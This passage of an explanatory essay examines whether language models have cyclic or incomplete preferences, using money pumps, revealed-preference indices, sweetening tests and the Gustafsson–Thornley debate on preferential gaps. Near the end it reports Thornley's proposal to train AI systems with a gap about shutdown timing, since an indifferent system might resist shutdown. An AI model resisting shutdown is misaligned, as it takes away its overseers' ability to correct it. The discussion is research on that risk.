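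The adjustment removes the cycle under greedy selection but does much less under independent sampling. With a 0.51 probability of picking A over C, about 26% of single-trial triples would still be cyclic, compared with 28% before the change. Even if the model always picked A over C, 16% would be cyclic, because it would still sometimes pick both B over A and C over B. A model whose answers are independent samples can avoid cycles among three options only if it is certain on enough of the pairs.

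Goldstein's main objection to this escape is that it makes a model worse at predicting text. People who accept A also tend to accept "A or B", so a model that breaks such connections will predict their words less accurately. The objection is strong for a model trained only on human writing, but a developer who cares about reliable choices may accept some loss of accuracy. Goldstein describes the size of the trade-off as a question for experiments.

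### Repairing the answers

Another approach is to leave the model alone and change its answers before anyone acts on them. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper took this approach in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, a 2025 paper for a conference on human and artificial rationality in Paris. According to Andrews, they observed that cyclic preferences leave language models open to money pumps, and that incoherent probabilities leave them open to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose whatever happens. They proposed to reduce both weaknesses by processing the models' outputs.

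A simple version of such a repair would collect the model's answers on every pair, find the ranking that agrees with the most answers, and use that ranking for all later trades. (This illustrates the approach and may not be their procedure.) A program that always followed the ranking would never go round the dean's circle.

With Goldstein's four orderings, however, three rankings fit equally well: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each agrees with two of the three majority answers. The repair has to pick one arbitrarily, and that choice determines which contract the user ends up with. Averaging the orderings would instead produce a three-way tie, and a program that treated the contracts as tied would pay no fees. Either repair protects the user's money, but the resulting consistency comes from the model and program together, so it isn't evidence that the model had a stable preference.

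### Putting a price on inconsistency

Counting cycles gives a violation worth a cent the same weight as one worth a thousand dollars. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) addressed this with the money pump index, which is the money a dealer could in principle extract from a shopper's inconsistent purchases, as a share of what the shopper spent.

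It applies to choices from budgets rather than pairwise choices. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1 on Monday, and a shopper spends $10 on four apples and two pears. On Tuesday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and the shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears. Each day's basket would have cost $8 at the other day's prices. On Monday the shopper paid $2 more for Monday's basket than Tuesday's would have cost, which suggests a preference for Monday's basket. Tuesday's purchase suggests the opposite preference.

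A dealer could buy the second basket for $8 on Monday and sell it to the shopper for $10 on Tuesday. He could also buy the first basket for $8 on Tuesday and sell it for $10 when Monday's prices return. He makes $4 on $20 of spending, so the index is 20%. For a longer cycle of purchases, in which the shopper buys basket x_k at prices p_k and could have afforded the next basket in the cycle, the formula is

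money pump index = Σ p_k · (x_k − x_{k+1}) / Σ p_k · x_k,

where p · x is the cost of basket x at prices p, and the basket after the last is the first.

In a paper revised in August 2026, the MIT economist Andrews proposes using measures of this kind on language models. A tester would give a model a role, such as a household's grocery buyer, and ask it to divide a budget among several goods at many different prices. By a theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat, the choices fit some well-behaved utility function exactly when they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. This condition is that if a chain of purchases reveals one basket to be at least as good as another, the shopper never bought the second when the first was strictly cheaper.

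This test doesn't require correct answers, so a computer can generate as many problems as the tester wants. The condition is necessary and sufficient for choices to fit a utility function, so if the choices meet it, no further test of the same choices could show that they don't fit one. Developers could report the size of the violations as a score or penalise them during training.

Andrews considers the money pump index for this purpose but prefers the critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, the tester multiplies each budget by the same factor when deciding which other baskets the shopper could have afforded, and finds the largest factor at which the contradictions disappear. In the example the factor is 0.8, which gives a penalty of 1 − 0.8, or 20%, the same as the money pump index.

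The two measures give different results when a basket costs exactly the full budget. Suppose that on Tuesday both fruits cost $1 and the shopper spends $6 on two apples and four pears. Monday's basket would also have cost $6. The choices still violate the axiom, and the money pump index is $2 out of $16, or 12.5%. But shrinking the budgets by any amount, however small, makes Monday's basket unaffordable on Tuesday and removes the contradiction, so Andrews's penalty is zero.

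If the shopper instead buys 3.99 apples and 2.02 pears on Monday, still for $10, the basket would cost $6.01 on Tuesday, a cent too much. The violation disappears and the money pump index drops from 12.5% to zero, although the basket has barely changed. Andrews considers such jumps unattractive in a penalty, because training adjusts a model in small steps and works better when small changes in the model's choices produce small changes in the score. His own measure avoids the jump but misses the violation at the exact tie, when Monday's basket would cost exactly $6 on Tuesday. He proves that such ties have zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from continuous distributions and the model spends its whole budget.

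There is little evidence yet about how current models would do. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the efficiency index in each of four kinds of decision, better than human subjects in similar experiments. That model is several generations old, and the problems involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. Andrews expects larger problems to be more demanding. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) have since applied a related measure to the forecasts of 15 models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, so their results concern beliefs rather than preferences.

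A high index on either measure would not show what caused the loss. A shopper who divided the budget at random would also violate the axiom, just as someone who chose by coin toss would pay the dean's fees. Andrews counts an inconsistency as a real violation even when it arises because a tester reworded the problem, which suits a developer who wants to protect users from such inconsistencies. To find out whether a model has cyclic preferences, the tester would also have to calculate the index for a simulated shopper who has a fixed utility function but whose choices vary as much as the model's, and check whether the model's losses are larger.

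## Telling a preferential gap from indifference and noise

Completeness is harder to test than transitivity, because a forced choice hides any pairs that the model doesn't rank. Suppose a model chooses between a career in law and one in music 100 times and picks each career 50 times. There are at least four possible explanations:

- It is indifferent between the careers and picks arbitrarily.
- It has a preferential gap between them and picks arbitrarily.
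- It always names the option that comes first, and the experimenter has pooled the answers from both orders.
- It answers at random without taking the careers into account.

If a model tends to name the first option, comparing the two orders will reveal it, because law will win every time it comes first and never when it comes second. But a model may name the first option only when it prefers neither, as GPT-4o seemed to do with $3,000 and a car in *Utility Engineering*. The habit doesn't show whether the model was indifferent or had a preferential gap.

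An experimenter could treat every inconsistent answer as a sign of indifference. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that this "would probably make indifference all-pervasive", since even a cycle among three options would become a three-way tie. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes their warning and replies that an experimenter can avoid the problem by restricting which options may count as tied. This restricted method still assumes that there are no preferential gaps.

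### Adding $100 to one career

The argument about the two careers can be turned into an experiment with three comparisons, each repeated many times in both orders:

1. Compare law (A) with music (B), and continue if the split is close to even.
2. Compare law with an extra $100 (A+) with law (A), to check that the model notices the money and prefers to have it.
3. Compare law with the extra $100 (A+) with music (B).

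The table gives illustrative figures for what different choosers would do, with both orders pooled. A chooser that responds to the $100 is assumed to pick it 98% of the time.

| Chooser | A over B | A+ over A | A+ over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between the careers | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Has a gap between the careers | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| Always names the first option | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

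If the language model has one noisy utility scale, an even split between A and B means that they have the same score, so A+ is as far above B as it is above A. If A+ beats A 98% of the time, their scores under the Bradley-Terry model differ by ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, and A+ must also beat B 98% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires a win rate over B of at least 98%, whatever the shape of the noise.

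A chooser with a preferential gap can violate weak stochastic transitivity without having cyclic preferences. It might pick A+ over A 98% of the time but split evenly between B and each of them. Because A does as well as B, and B as well as A+, weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat A+ at least 50% of the time, but A does so only 2% of the time, 48 percentage points short. The majority choices still can't form a cycle, because neither A nor A+ has a majority against B. The triangle inequality also holds, because the largest sum around the three options is 0.98 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.98, below the limit of 2. Chawla and colleagues rejected a single noisy ordering for nearly every model and task, but gaps alone could produce that result, so it doesn't show that the models had cyclic preferences.

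The last comparison needs few calls. In 20 calls, a chooser that picks A+ 98% of the time will almost always pick it at least 16 times, while one that picks at random will do so less than 1% of the time.

An experimenter also has to decide how uneven a split must be to count as a preference. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, avoid relying on a single cut-off by converting choice frequencies into a series of definite choices, one for each value of a parameter, and checking whether each is rational. In the example, every cut-off from just above 50% up to 98% implies that the model prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. This pattern violates transitivity if the missing preferences are ties, but not if they are gaps.

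### Noise that depends on the pair

The same three percentages could come from a model with complete preferences if its noise varies from pair to pair. Two descriptions of law that differ only by $100 are easy to compare. Law and music differ in many ways, so the $100 may have little effect on a noisy comparison between them. If it raised the win rate from 50% to 52%, an experimenter would need about 4,900 comparisons to detect the difference reliably.

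A larger improvement makes the difference easier to see. If the noise follows a bell curve and utility rises in proportion to money, an extra $1,000 would bring the win rate to 69%, and $4,000 would bring it to 98%. A model that has a wide gap and chooses at random within it would stay at 50% until the improvement was large enough to settle the choice. About 50 comparisons at $1,000 could distinguish these two models. This test would miss a gap narrower than $1,000, so the experimenter should try several amounts.

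Another check is to improve music instead of law. A Thurstonian model can keep the rate for A+ over B close to 50% by giving music a very large variance, but it would also predict nearly even splits between music and a slightly better version of music. If the language model reliably picks the better version there too, a large variance for music can't explain the near-even split between A+ and B.

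The test works only if the model sometimes picks A and sometimes picks B. A model with a preferential gap might always pick law, even with $100 added to music. A model with a strong preference for law would do the same.

### A hundred seven-step ladders

In June 2026, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested language models with repeated improvements to outcomes in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and rewrote each as a ladder of seven statements, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. They changed the quality or severity of one feature at a time, rather than a quantity such as an amount of money.

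Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the statements and human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then judged 146 ladders in three ways:

- whether it preferred the higher of any two steps at least 95% of the time
- whether each step changed only the intended feature
- whether it could put all seven shuffled statements in the right order

The main experiment used the 100 ladders that survived all three checks. The check on individual steps was lenient, because the researchers dropped a ladder only if they had strong evidence against at least four of its six steps. Only nine of the 146 ladders passed outright under this check, and the researchers kept another 115 with inconclusive results.

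The researchers compared every step with the same 30 statements, asking about each pair ten times in each order at a temperature of 0. Each combination of a ladder and a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, and each model produced 3,000 curves. A curve passes the strict test if it never falls, so that p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇. Rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% would pass, but even a small drop from one step to the next would make the curve fail.

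They also used two less strict measures. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test is a test for a statistically significant upward trend. Isotonic regression fits the closest curve that only rises or only falls, and its R², which is at most 1, is the share of the variation that the curve explains. The table covers the six models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model, reasoning off → on | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant rise | Isotonic R² |
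|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 0.930 → 0.955 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% | 0.957 → 0.955 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% | 0.965 → 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% | 0.932 → 0.962 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% | 0.880 → 0.914 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% | 0.853 → 0.928 |

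Reasoning raised the strict score for five of the six models but lowered it for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Larger models didn't consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini beat GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B reached 60.0% and 58.2% without reasoning. Averaged over all 16 configurations, 59.5% of curves passed the strict test and 77.2% had a significant rise.

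In another test, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted choices from the step on the ladder and the comparison statement. They compared randomly chosen trials in which the model had picked the ladder statement with ones in which it hadn't, and measured how often the formula gave the first kind a higher probability of that choice. On held-out pairs, the average was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the steps, so the models did respond to the improvements.

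When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, their choices matched the intended order 97% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to incoherent values. They regard a model's preferences as intransitive if it picks A over B and A+ over A, but B over A+.

### Gaps and falling curves

That conclusion follows if every pick expresses a preference. But if the model has a preferential gap between B and both versions of A, its picks of A over B and B over A+ may both be arbitrary. Together with its pick of A+ over A, they form a cycle, even though the model's only preference is for A+ over A.

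If the model has a preferential gap, improving the ladder statement shouldn't change how often the model picks it, so the curve should be flat. An exactly flat curve passes the strict test because the win rate never falls. But whether the measured curve stays flat depends on how the model picks when it has no preference. The following calculations assume a gap that covers all seven steps.

| How the model picks | Flat curves that would fail |
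|---|---|
| Always names the first option | 0% |
| Gives one arbitrary answer for each step and repeats it in every trial | 94% |
| Gives one arbitrary answer for each step and order, and repeats it | 97% |
| Tosses a coin in each of the 20 trials | 99.8% |

The strict test therefore fails almost every flat curve produced by arbitrary picks, unless the picks follow a fixed habit. It can also fail a model with a single noisy scale. With the seven true rates from the passing example above, 20 independent trials per step would produce a fall somewhere more than half the time. The actual experiment should have less sampling noise, because a temperature of 0 makes repeated answers more alike. The appendix defines two checks to tell real falls from sampling noise, but Ajayi and colleagues report no results from either.

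They report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, which they take as a sign of decisive preferences. But at temperature 0, an arbitrary pick can look as decisive as a strong preference, and a small change in wording between steps may reverse that pick.

The trend test limits how much a full-length gap can explain, since such a gap should leave the curve flat. Without reasoning, 86.1% of GPT-5.4 Nano's curves rose significantly but only 25.3% never fell, so at least 60.8% rose overall and dipped somewhere. A narrower gap could still produce these curves. For example, the model might prefer the comparison statement to the bottom two steps, prefer the top two steps to the comparison statement, and have a gap at the three steps in between. If it gave one arbitrary answer at each of those three steps, the curve would rise overall but dip somewhere half the time.

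Claude Opus 4.6 has the opposite pattern. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves never fell but only 58.0% rose significantly, so at least 22% never fell yet had no detectable trend. These curves could reflect a gap, or a preference too strong for any of the seven versions to change. Repeating the comparisons at a temperature of 1, or reading the token probabilities, would help distinguish the two. A strong preference should keep the rates near 0% or 100%, while a gap could produce rates nearer 50%.

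Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise should affect all subjects equally, whereas they found more failures on contested subjects. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. People might also expect more preferential gaps on contested subjects. But the evidence for either explanation is thin, because life and species had only four ladders, personal freedom had three, and religion, another weak category, had one.

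### Letting the model decline

A more direct approach is to give the chooser other ways to answer. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most people's choices came close to maximising a utility function, usually one with more than three ties. Allowing only one choice per menu would have hidden those ties. But people might also choose both options because of a preferential gap, so an experimenter would still need to improve one option slightly and ask again.

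Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two reasons why people might decline to choose. A person deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers has strong reasons on both sides, while someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag has hardly any reason to care. If forced to choose, both may answer arbitrarily. In simulations, letting respondents report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when a single answer covered both conflict and indifference. Language models, however, might not report such states accurately.

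*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose solutions to problems such as matching people with each other. The models often picked a solution with a different property from the one they said they were aiming for, and the mismatch was greater when the preferences in the problem were incomplete or tied. This gives some reason to doubt a model's statement that it can't rank two options, so an experimenter should check the statement against the model's choices.

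In January 2026 Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested four axioms of expected utility theory on several families of models, allowing them to answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". Each axiom had its own test:

- **Completeness:** The model answered each question twice, with the options in opposite orders.
- **Transitivity:** The model compared every pair in a set of three, and a cycle counted as a violation.
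- **Continuity:** The model chose between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. Its choices should switch only once.
- **Independence:** The researchers mixed two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportions, which should not reverse the model's preference between them.

Models that wrote out their reasoning satisfied the axioms more often, but the prompts for continuity and independence told the models to maximise their monetary gain. A high score on those two tests therefore shows that a model can follow that instruction consistently. It doesn't show that the model already preferred to maximise its gain before being told to.

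According to the appendix, a model fails the completeness test if it says it can't decide, for example by answering "undecidable" or "incomparable", or if its answer changes with the order of the options. The completeness score combines these two kinds of failure, although an answer of "incomparable" would be evidence of a gap, while an answer that changes with the order could come from a simple habit of favoring one position.

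The allowed answers also gave a model with a preferential gap no accurate way to report it. The closest was "Indifferent". In one of the paper's examples, Qwen 3 8B was asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It wrote repeatedly that it wasn't sure without knowing the interest rate, then answered "Indifferent". In another, it reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" to a choice between $20 and $30 because an AI can't receive money, but its final answer was the $30. "Indifferent" can therefore reflect missing information or reasoning that the question doesn't apply to an AI, as well as a tie.

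The "completeness index" in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures the probability that a model picks one of the offered options at all. Like the average confidence in *Utility Engineering*, it doesn't test for preferential gaps.

### Agreement among several utilities

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann questioned whether rationality requires completeness, meaning preferences without gaps. Someone might prefer cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if the chances are swapped, but be unwilling to name the exact odds at which they would switch. Aumann showed that much of utility theory survives without completeness, although a higher utility no longer implies a preference.

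Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok strengthened this result by replacing the single utility function with a set of them. Their paper, *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2001), appeared in a journal in 2004. If preferences over gambles satisfy the other standard axioms, there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as preferred as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

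where E_p[u] is the expected utility of gamble p according to u. The person has a preference only when the functions agree. For the two careers, two functions are enough:

| What the function favours | Music | Law | Law with $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 10 | 10.01 |
| Creative work | 10 | 5 | 5.01 |

Both functions rank law with the extra $100 above law without it, so the person prefers law with the $100. The functions rank law and music in opposite orders, and adding $100 to law doesn't change that, so the person has a preferential gap between the two careers. If every $100 adds 0.01 to law's score, law would need an extra $50,000 to match music on the second function, and with any more than that the person would prefer law. The person would be indifferent only if both functions gave the two careers equal scores.

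These preferences are always transitive. If every function puts A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then every function puts A at least as high as C. The person can lack a ranking for many pairs, but their preferences can't form a cycle.

### Reading a model's orderings as utilities

The orderings that Chawla and colleagues inferred from language models resemble such a set of orderings. If half of a model's answers followed the ordering "law with $100, law, music" and the other half followed "music, law with $100, law", the sweetening test would show the same pattern as it would for a preferential gap. Both orderings rank law with the extra $100 above law alone, but the first puts music last and the second puts it first.

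But a mixture lets one ordering decide each answer, whereas the several-utilities account requires all the functions to agree before it counts a preference. In Goldstein's model with four rankings, for example, the majority answers form a cycle over the three contracts, but no two contracts have the same order in all four rankings. If each ranking represents a utility function, the model has a preferential gap between every two contracts and no cyclic preferences. Under greedy selection, it would still accept every swap the dean offered.

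The mixture also gives each ordering a weight. Suppose an ordering with a weight of 0.9 puts A first and one with a weight of 0.1 puts B first. A model that follows each ordering without error would pick A 90% of the time, which looks like a clear preference. But the two orderings disagree, so under the several-utilities account, this is a gap. An experimenter could ignore orderings with small weights, but would then have to choose a cut-off that the theory doesn't supply.

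Some of the orderings are clearly not values, such as DeepSeek-R1's conflicting orderings for city populations. The case for calling them values is stronger for moral choices, but Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several orderings. Their tasks also included no gambles over outcomes, so the orderings don't have the expected utilities that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem requires.

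To test whether the orderings act as several utilities, an experimenter could estimate them from one set of choices, then offer the model improved options, gambles and a chance to decline. If they do, the model should decline mainly where the orderings disagree, and an improvement should determine the choice only when it is large enough to make them agree. Forced choices alone probably can't distinguish several utilities from a single noisy scale, because a model that draws one of many utility functions at random would also pick the improved option more often as the improvement grew.

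Evidence of gaps also wouldn't rule out cycles. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found both incompleteness and intransitivity in its data on choice under uncertainty. It notes that a theory with both gaps and cycles of strict preference is coherent in principle, although nobody has yet developed one in the standard form for choices between gambles. An experimenter who finds gaps in a model's preferences would still have to look for cycles among the pairs the model ranks.

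## Whether declining to rank options protects against exploitation

An agent that doesn't rank law against music has no preference cycle for the dean to exploit, but a dealer may still be able to take its money. The simplest attempt uses two swaps, and Gustafsson traces it to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

Suppose the agent holds an offer from a law firm (A). The dealer proposes to exchange it for a place in an orchestra (B), and then to exchange that place for the same law job at $100 less (A−). The agent prefers A to A− but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It may accept the orchestra place, since it doesn't prefer the law job, and then accept the worse law job, since it doesn't prefer the orchestra. If it makes both trades, it ends up with its original job at $100 less.

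The recruit with cyclic preferences wanted every swap, whereas this agent could refuse either one without violating any preference. The dealer may just exchange an orchestra place for a law job and make no profit. Gustafsson accepts that this is an implausible way to exploit anyone. To show that the gap in the agent's preferences is irrational, he needs a money pump that the agent's own reasoning commits it to.

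### Gustafsson's argument against gaps

Gustafsson begins by arguing that the agent should not have given up the law job. He relies on four premises:

1. It is irrational to accept both swaps, because the agent knowingly ends with A− when it could have kept A.
2. If a series of choices is irrational and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the series is irrational.
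3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open (Decision-Tree Separability).
4. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent actually goes on to do.

At the last swap, the agent can either keep B or take A−. Since it prefers neither to the other, taking A− is not irrational, so the mistake must have been exchanging A for B. By the last premise, that exchange was a mistake even if the agent would then have kept B. A rational agent with this gap will keep A as a precaution.

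The argument depends mostly on Decision-Tree Separability. Without it, the agent could take the orchestra place and then reject the worse law job because it had given up a better one.

The precaution defeats Chang's pump, so Gustafsson designed a pump that exploits the precaution. The agent again starts with A. The dealer makes up to four offers and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Offer | What the agent has if it accepts |
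|---|---|
| 1 | the law job at $100 less (A−) |
| 2 | the law job at $200 less (A−−) |
| 3 | the orchestra place (B) |
| 4 | the orchestra place at $100 less (B−) |

An agent keeps A if it refuses all four offers. But suppose it reasons backward from the last one. There it has a gap between A and B−, so it might take B−. At the third offer, accepting gives it B, while refusing might lead to B− and can't lead to anything it prefers to B, so by the same precaution it takes B. The second offer is therefore a choice between A−− and B, and it might pick either. At the first offer, accepting gives it A−, while refusing might lead to A−− and can't lead to anything it prefers to A−. So it accepts A−, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

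As with the upfront pump, Gustafsson shows that the argument works even if the agent doesn't trust itself after a mistake. He also describes a longer version in which the agent loses a large sum, provided small amounts of money never remove the gap. The argument requires the gap to remain when either option is made slightly worse. He argues that it should, because whatever makes the comparison perplexing should make it just as perplexing in the other direction, which seems right for the two careers.

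The precaution is easier to doubt. A commenter online pointed out that the agent controls its later choices, so it can simply refuse B−. Gustafsson answers that even if the agent is certain how it would break such a tie, his premises are no less plausible, because they don't depend on its beliefs. If the agent insists that it would be irrational to depart from its tie-breaking rule, it is denying Decision-Tree Separability. This reply is consistent, but it relies heavily on that premise, because an agent that knows it will keep A is still supposed to pay $100 when it has nothing to guard against.

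Rabinowicz questioned the premise that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice. He represented the preference gap between A and B as indecision between two orderings, which rank the options from best to worst as B, A, A− and as A, A−, B. Giving up A for B is an improvement on the first ordering, and giving up B for A− is an improvement on the second. The agent still ends up with A−, which is worse than A on both orderings. Gustafsson replied that the example assumes an agent that ignores its future choices. Rabinowicz then suggested an agent that wrongly expects to keep B. Gustafsson answered that a ban on the whole series is of no practical use to the agent unless it rules out a particular choice.

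Completing one's preferences wouldn't remove every risk of exploitation either. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) considers agents that rank every option but care whether they know the odds. It shows that such an agent must, in some situation, prefer one bet to another while knowing that learning the answer to some open question would reverse its preference, whatever the answer. The agent will pay a small fee to avoid learning the answer, even though it could have kept the bet it preferred for free by hearing the answer and declining to switch.

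### Refusing anything worse than what one gave up

Thornley thinks an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After exchanging the law job for the orchestra place, the agent won't accept the law job at $100 less, because it prefers the original law job, which it gave up. It keeps the orchestra place, which it doesn't consider worse than the original law job.

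The policy also protects the agent against the four offers. An agent that refuses A− will not later take A−−, and one that refuses B will not later take B−. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B. Neither is worse than A−, so the agent has no reason to pay.

Thornley also argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose it did. The agent has passed up A and now faces a choice between B and C. It prefers B, but the policy rules out B because the agent prefers A to B. By transitivity, it also prefers A to C. An agent that looked ahead wouldn't have passed up A, since it prefers A to both remaining options. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the offers in advance, and that it can reason backward from them.

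Foresight matters less when the agent can always keep what it holds. If it prefers nothing it has given up to its current option, then by transitivity it also prefers nothing it has given up to any improvement on that option. It can therefore accept every improvement without breaking the policy. But a dealer who can take the current option away may leave the agent with only options that the policy forbids. Suppose the agent exchanges A for a voucher that the dealer says will buy the orchestra place, and then learns that it buys only A− or A−−. The policy forbids both, but the agent should obviously take A−. Its loss comes from the dealer's false description, not from its preferences.

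Transitivity is harder to do without. Consider an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It might pick C over A, pay a cent to exchange C for B, and pay another cent to exchange B for A, ending up with A minus two cents. The policy would forbid the first payment, because the agent gave up A and likes B minus a cent less than A. But the agent prefers B minus a cent to the C it holds, so here the policy goes against a preference.

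An agent with foresight would avoid this loss by choosing A at the start. But a commenter noticed that the agent would also pay a cent for A at the start to avoid the later offers, even though it might have picked C for free without them. Thornley called this behaviour weird and was inclined to call it irrational, but he pointed out that the agent never ends up with something it likes less than another available option.

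In the same discussion, Thornley wrote that he had become less convinced that it is reasonable to assume advanced AI systems will know their future offers when predicting how they will behave. A language model that receives one offer per prompt normally does not know what the next offer will be.

Other commenters thought Thornley conceded too much with this policy. One said that he had dropped the assumption of completeness only by adding assumptions about foresight, reasoning and a special policy, and that the resulting agent was almost an expected utility maximiser. Thornley agreed that he had added these assumptions, and that an agent with a single gap in its preferences would be almost an expected utility maximiser. But he replied that an agent can have any number of gaps and might then behave very differently.

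### A plan kept only where preferences are silent

The policy resembles resolute choice in that the agent refuses A− because of something that happened earlier. It is closest to the modest version, in which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes a bolder version, in which an agent foresees the pump and refuses to trade, even if this means choosing options it disprefers along the way. Thornley's agent never has to choose a dispreferred option, as long as his assumptions hold.

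Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice, that it is irrational to act against one's own preferences, therefore doesn't apply to the modest version. He objects instead that the agent can lose its reason for sticking to the plan. Suppose the agent plans to refuse all four offers and has reached the last one, where it can keep A or take B−. It originally rejected ending with B− because it could have had B instead. B is no longer available, so Gustafsson can't see what would be irrational about taking B− now.

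Thornley needs only an agent that refuses B−, even if accepting it would not be irrational. Nothing in the agent's preferences counts against refusing. Gustafsson himself says that keeping to a plan in this way conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability only if rationality requires doing so. So an agent may follow Thornley's policy as a habit without breaking any of Gustafsson's rules.

Gustafsson and Thornley can both be right, because Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires and Thornley is predicting how AI systems will behave. Gustafsson thinks a habit can't justify gaps in preferences unless rationality requires the habit, but Thornley's prediction only requires that a system have the habit reliably. An experimenter would have to test whether a given system does.

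### Two swaps without a record

To follow the policy, an agent needs a record of what it has given up. The record can be short, because once the agent has given up something better than A, it can drop A from the record. Anything worse than A is also worse than the better option, so the policy already excludes it.

A language model has this record only if it appears in the context. Suppose each offer comes in a fresh call, and the prompt names only the current option and the one on offer. Suppose also that the model accepts any swap between unranked options half the time. After one offer of B for A and, if it accepts, one offer of A− for B, the possible results are:

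| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Keeps A | 50% |
| Ends with B | 25% |
| Ends with A− | 25% |

The two-step loss therefore occurs in a quarter of runs. It would occur in 81% of runs if the model accepted unranked swaps 90% of the time, and in 1% if it accepted them 10% of the time.

A dealer who repeats each offer until the model accepts needs four offers on average to gain $100. He can then offer the orchestra place at $100 less, then the law job at $200 less, and so on. If the gap depends only on the difference in pay, it never closes, so the losses continue until there is no pay left to cut. Without a record of its earlier choices, an agent that picks arbitrarily within a gap can lose as much as an agent with cyclic preferences.

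A model that keeps one ordering throughout a conversation avoids this loss, just as it avoided the dean's circle. If it ranks the options B, A, A−, it switches to the orchestra place and stays there. If it ranks them A, A−, B, it keeps the law job.

An experimenter could run the two swaps in separate calls, then in a single conversation, and then in separate calls with a note listing what the model has given up. If adding the note cuts losses from a quarter of runs to almost none, the model is using it to avoid exploitation. The experimenter should also check that the note doesn't make the model refuse every swap, including clear improvements.

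### Whether the gaps fill in

Some critics doubt that an agent following Thornley's policy still has incomplete preferences. One commenter argued that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, and that an agent that acts consistently with its past choices looks from outside like one with complete preferences. Thornley replied that this depends on what the preferences are about. If they are about whole histories of trades, almost any behaviour fits some complete ranking, so a money-pump argument can't be used to predict anything. But an observer can see the gap if the preferences are about options such as law and music. The agent refuses to swap B for A− if it has previously given up A, but might make the same swap if it started with B, and no single ranking of A, B and A− explains both choices.

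Another commenter suggested describing the agent as if it picked a utility function at random before the first offer and followed it throughout. As in the several-utilities account, a gap would mean that the functions disagree. Thornley thought this sounded right and noted that it roughly matched an existing theorem. The description also explains why the policy works. In any one run, the agent's choices look like those of a utility maximiser, and the gap shows up only when runs are compared.

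This matters to Thornley because he has proposed making AI systems safer by training them to have a gap between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. If a system were merely indifferent, any small advantage to staying on would lead it to resist shutdown. With a gap, it could still have no preference despite a small advantage. The proposal might fail if experience gradually turned the gaps into rankings, a danger that researchers call trammelling.

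*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) examines the danger formally. Petersen's agent considers whole plans and excludes any currently acceptable plan that was worse than another plan available earlier. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, opportunistic if it also never accepts one without being compelled or passes up a sure gain, and invulnerable if it is both.

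Petersen proves that agents following this rule are invulnerable when they know what will follow from each choice, and in a wide range of cases where they don't. The proofs don't require full transitivity, only that no chain of "at least as preferred" judgments containing a strict preference returns to its starting point. But Petersen also shows that a similar rule without the exclusion can leave an agent with a worse result than it could have had, even if the agent reasons backward.

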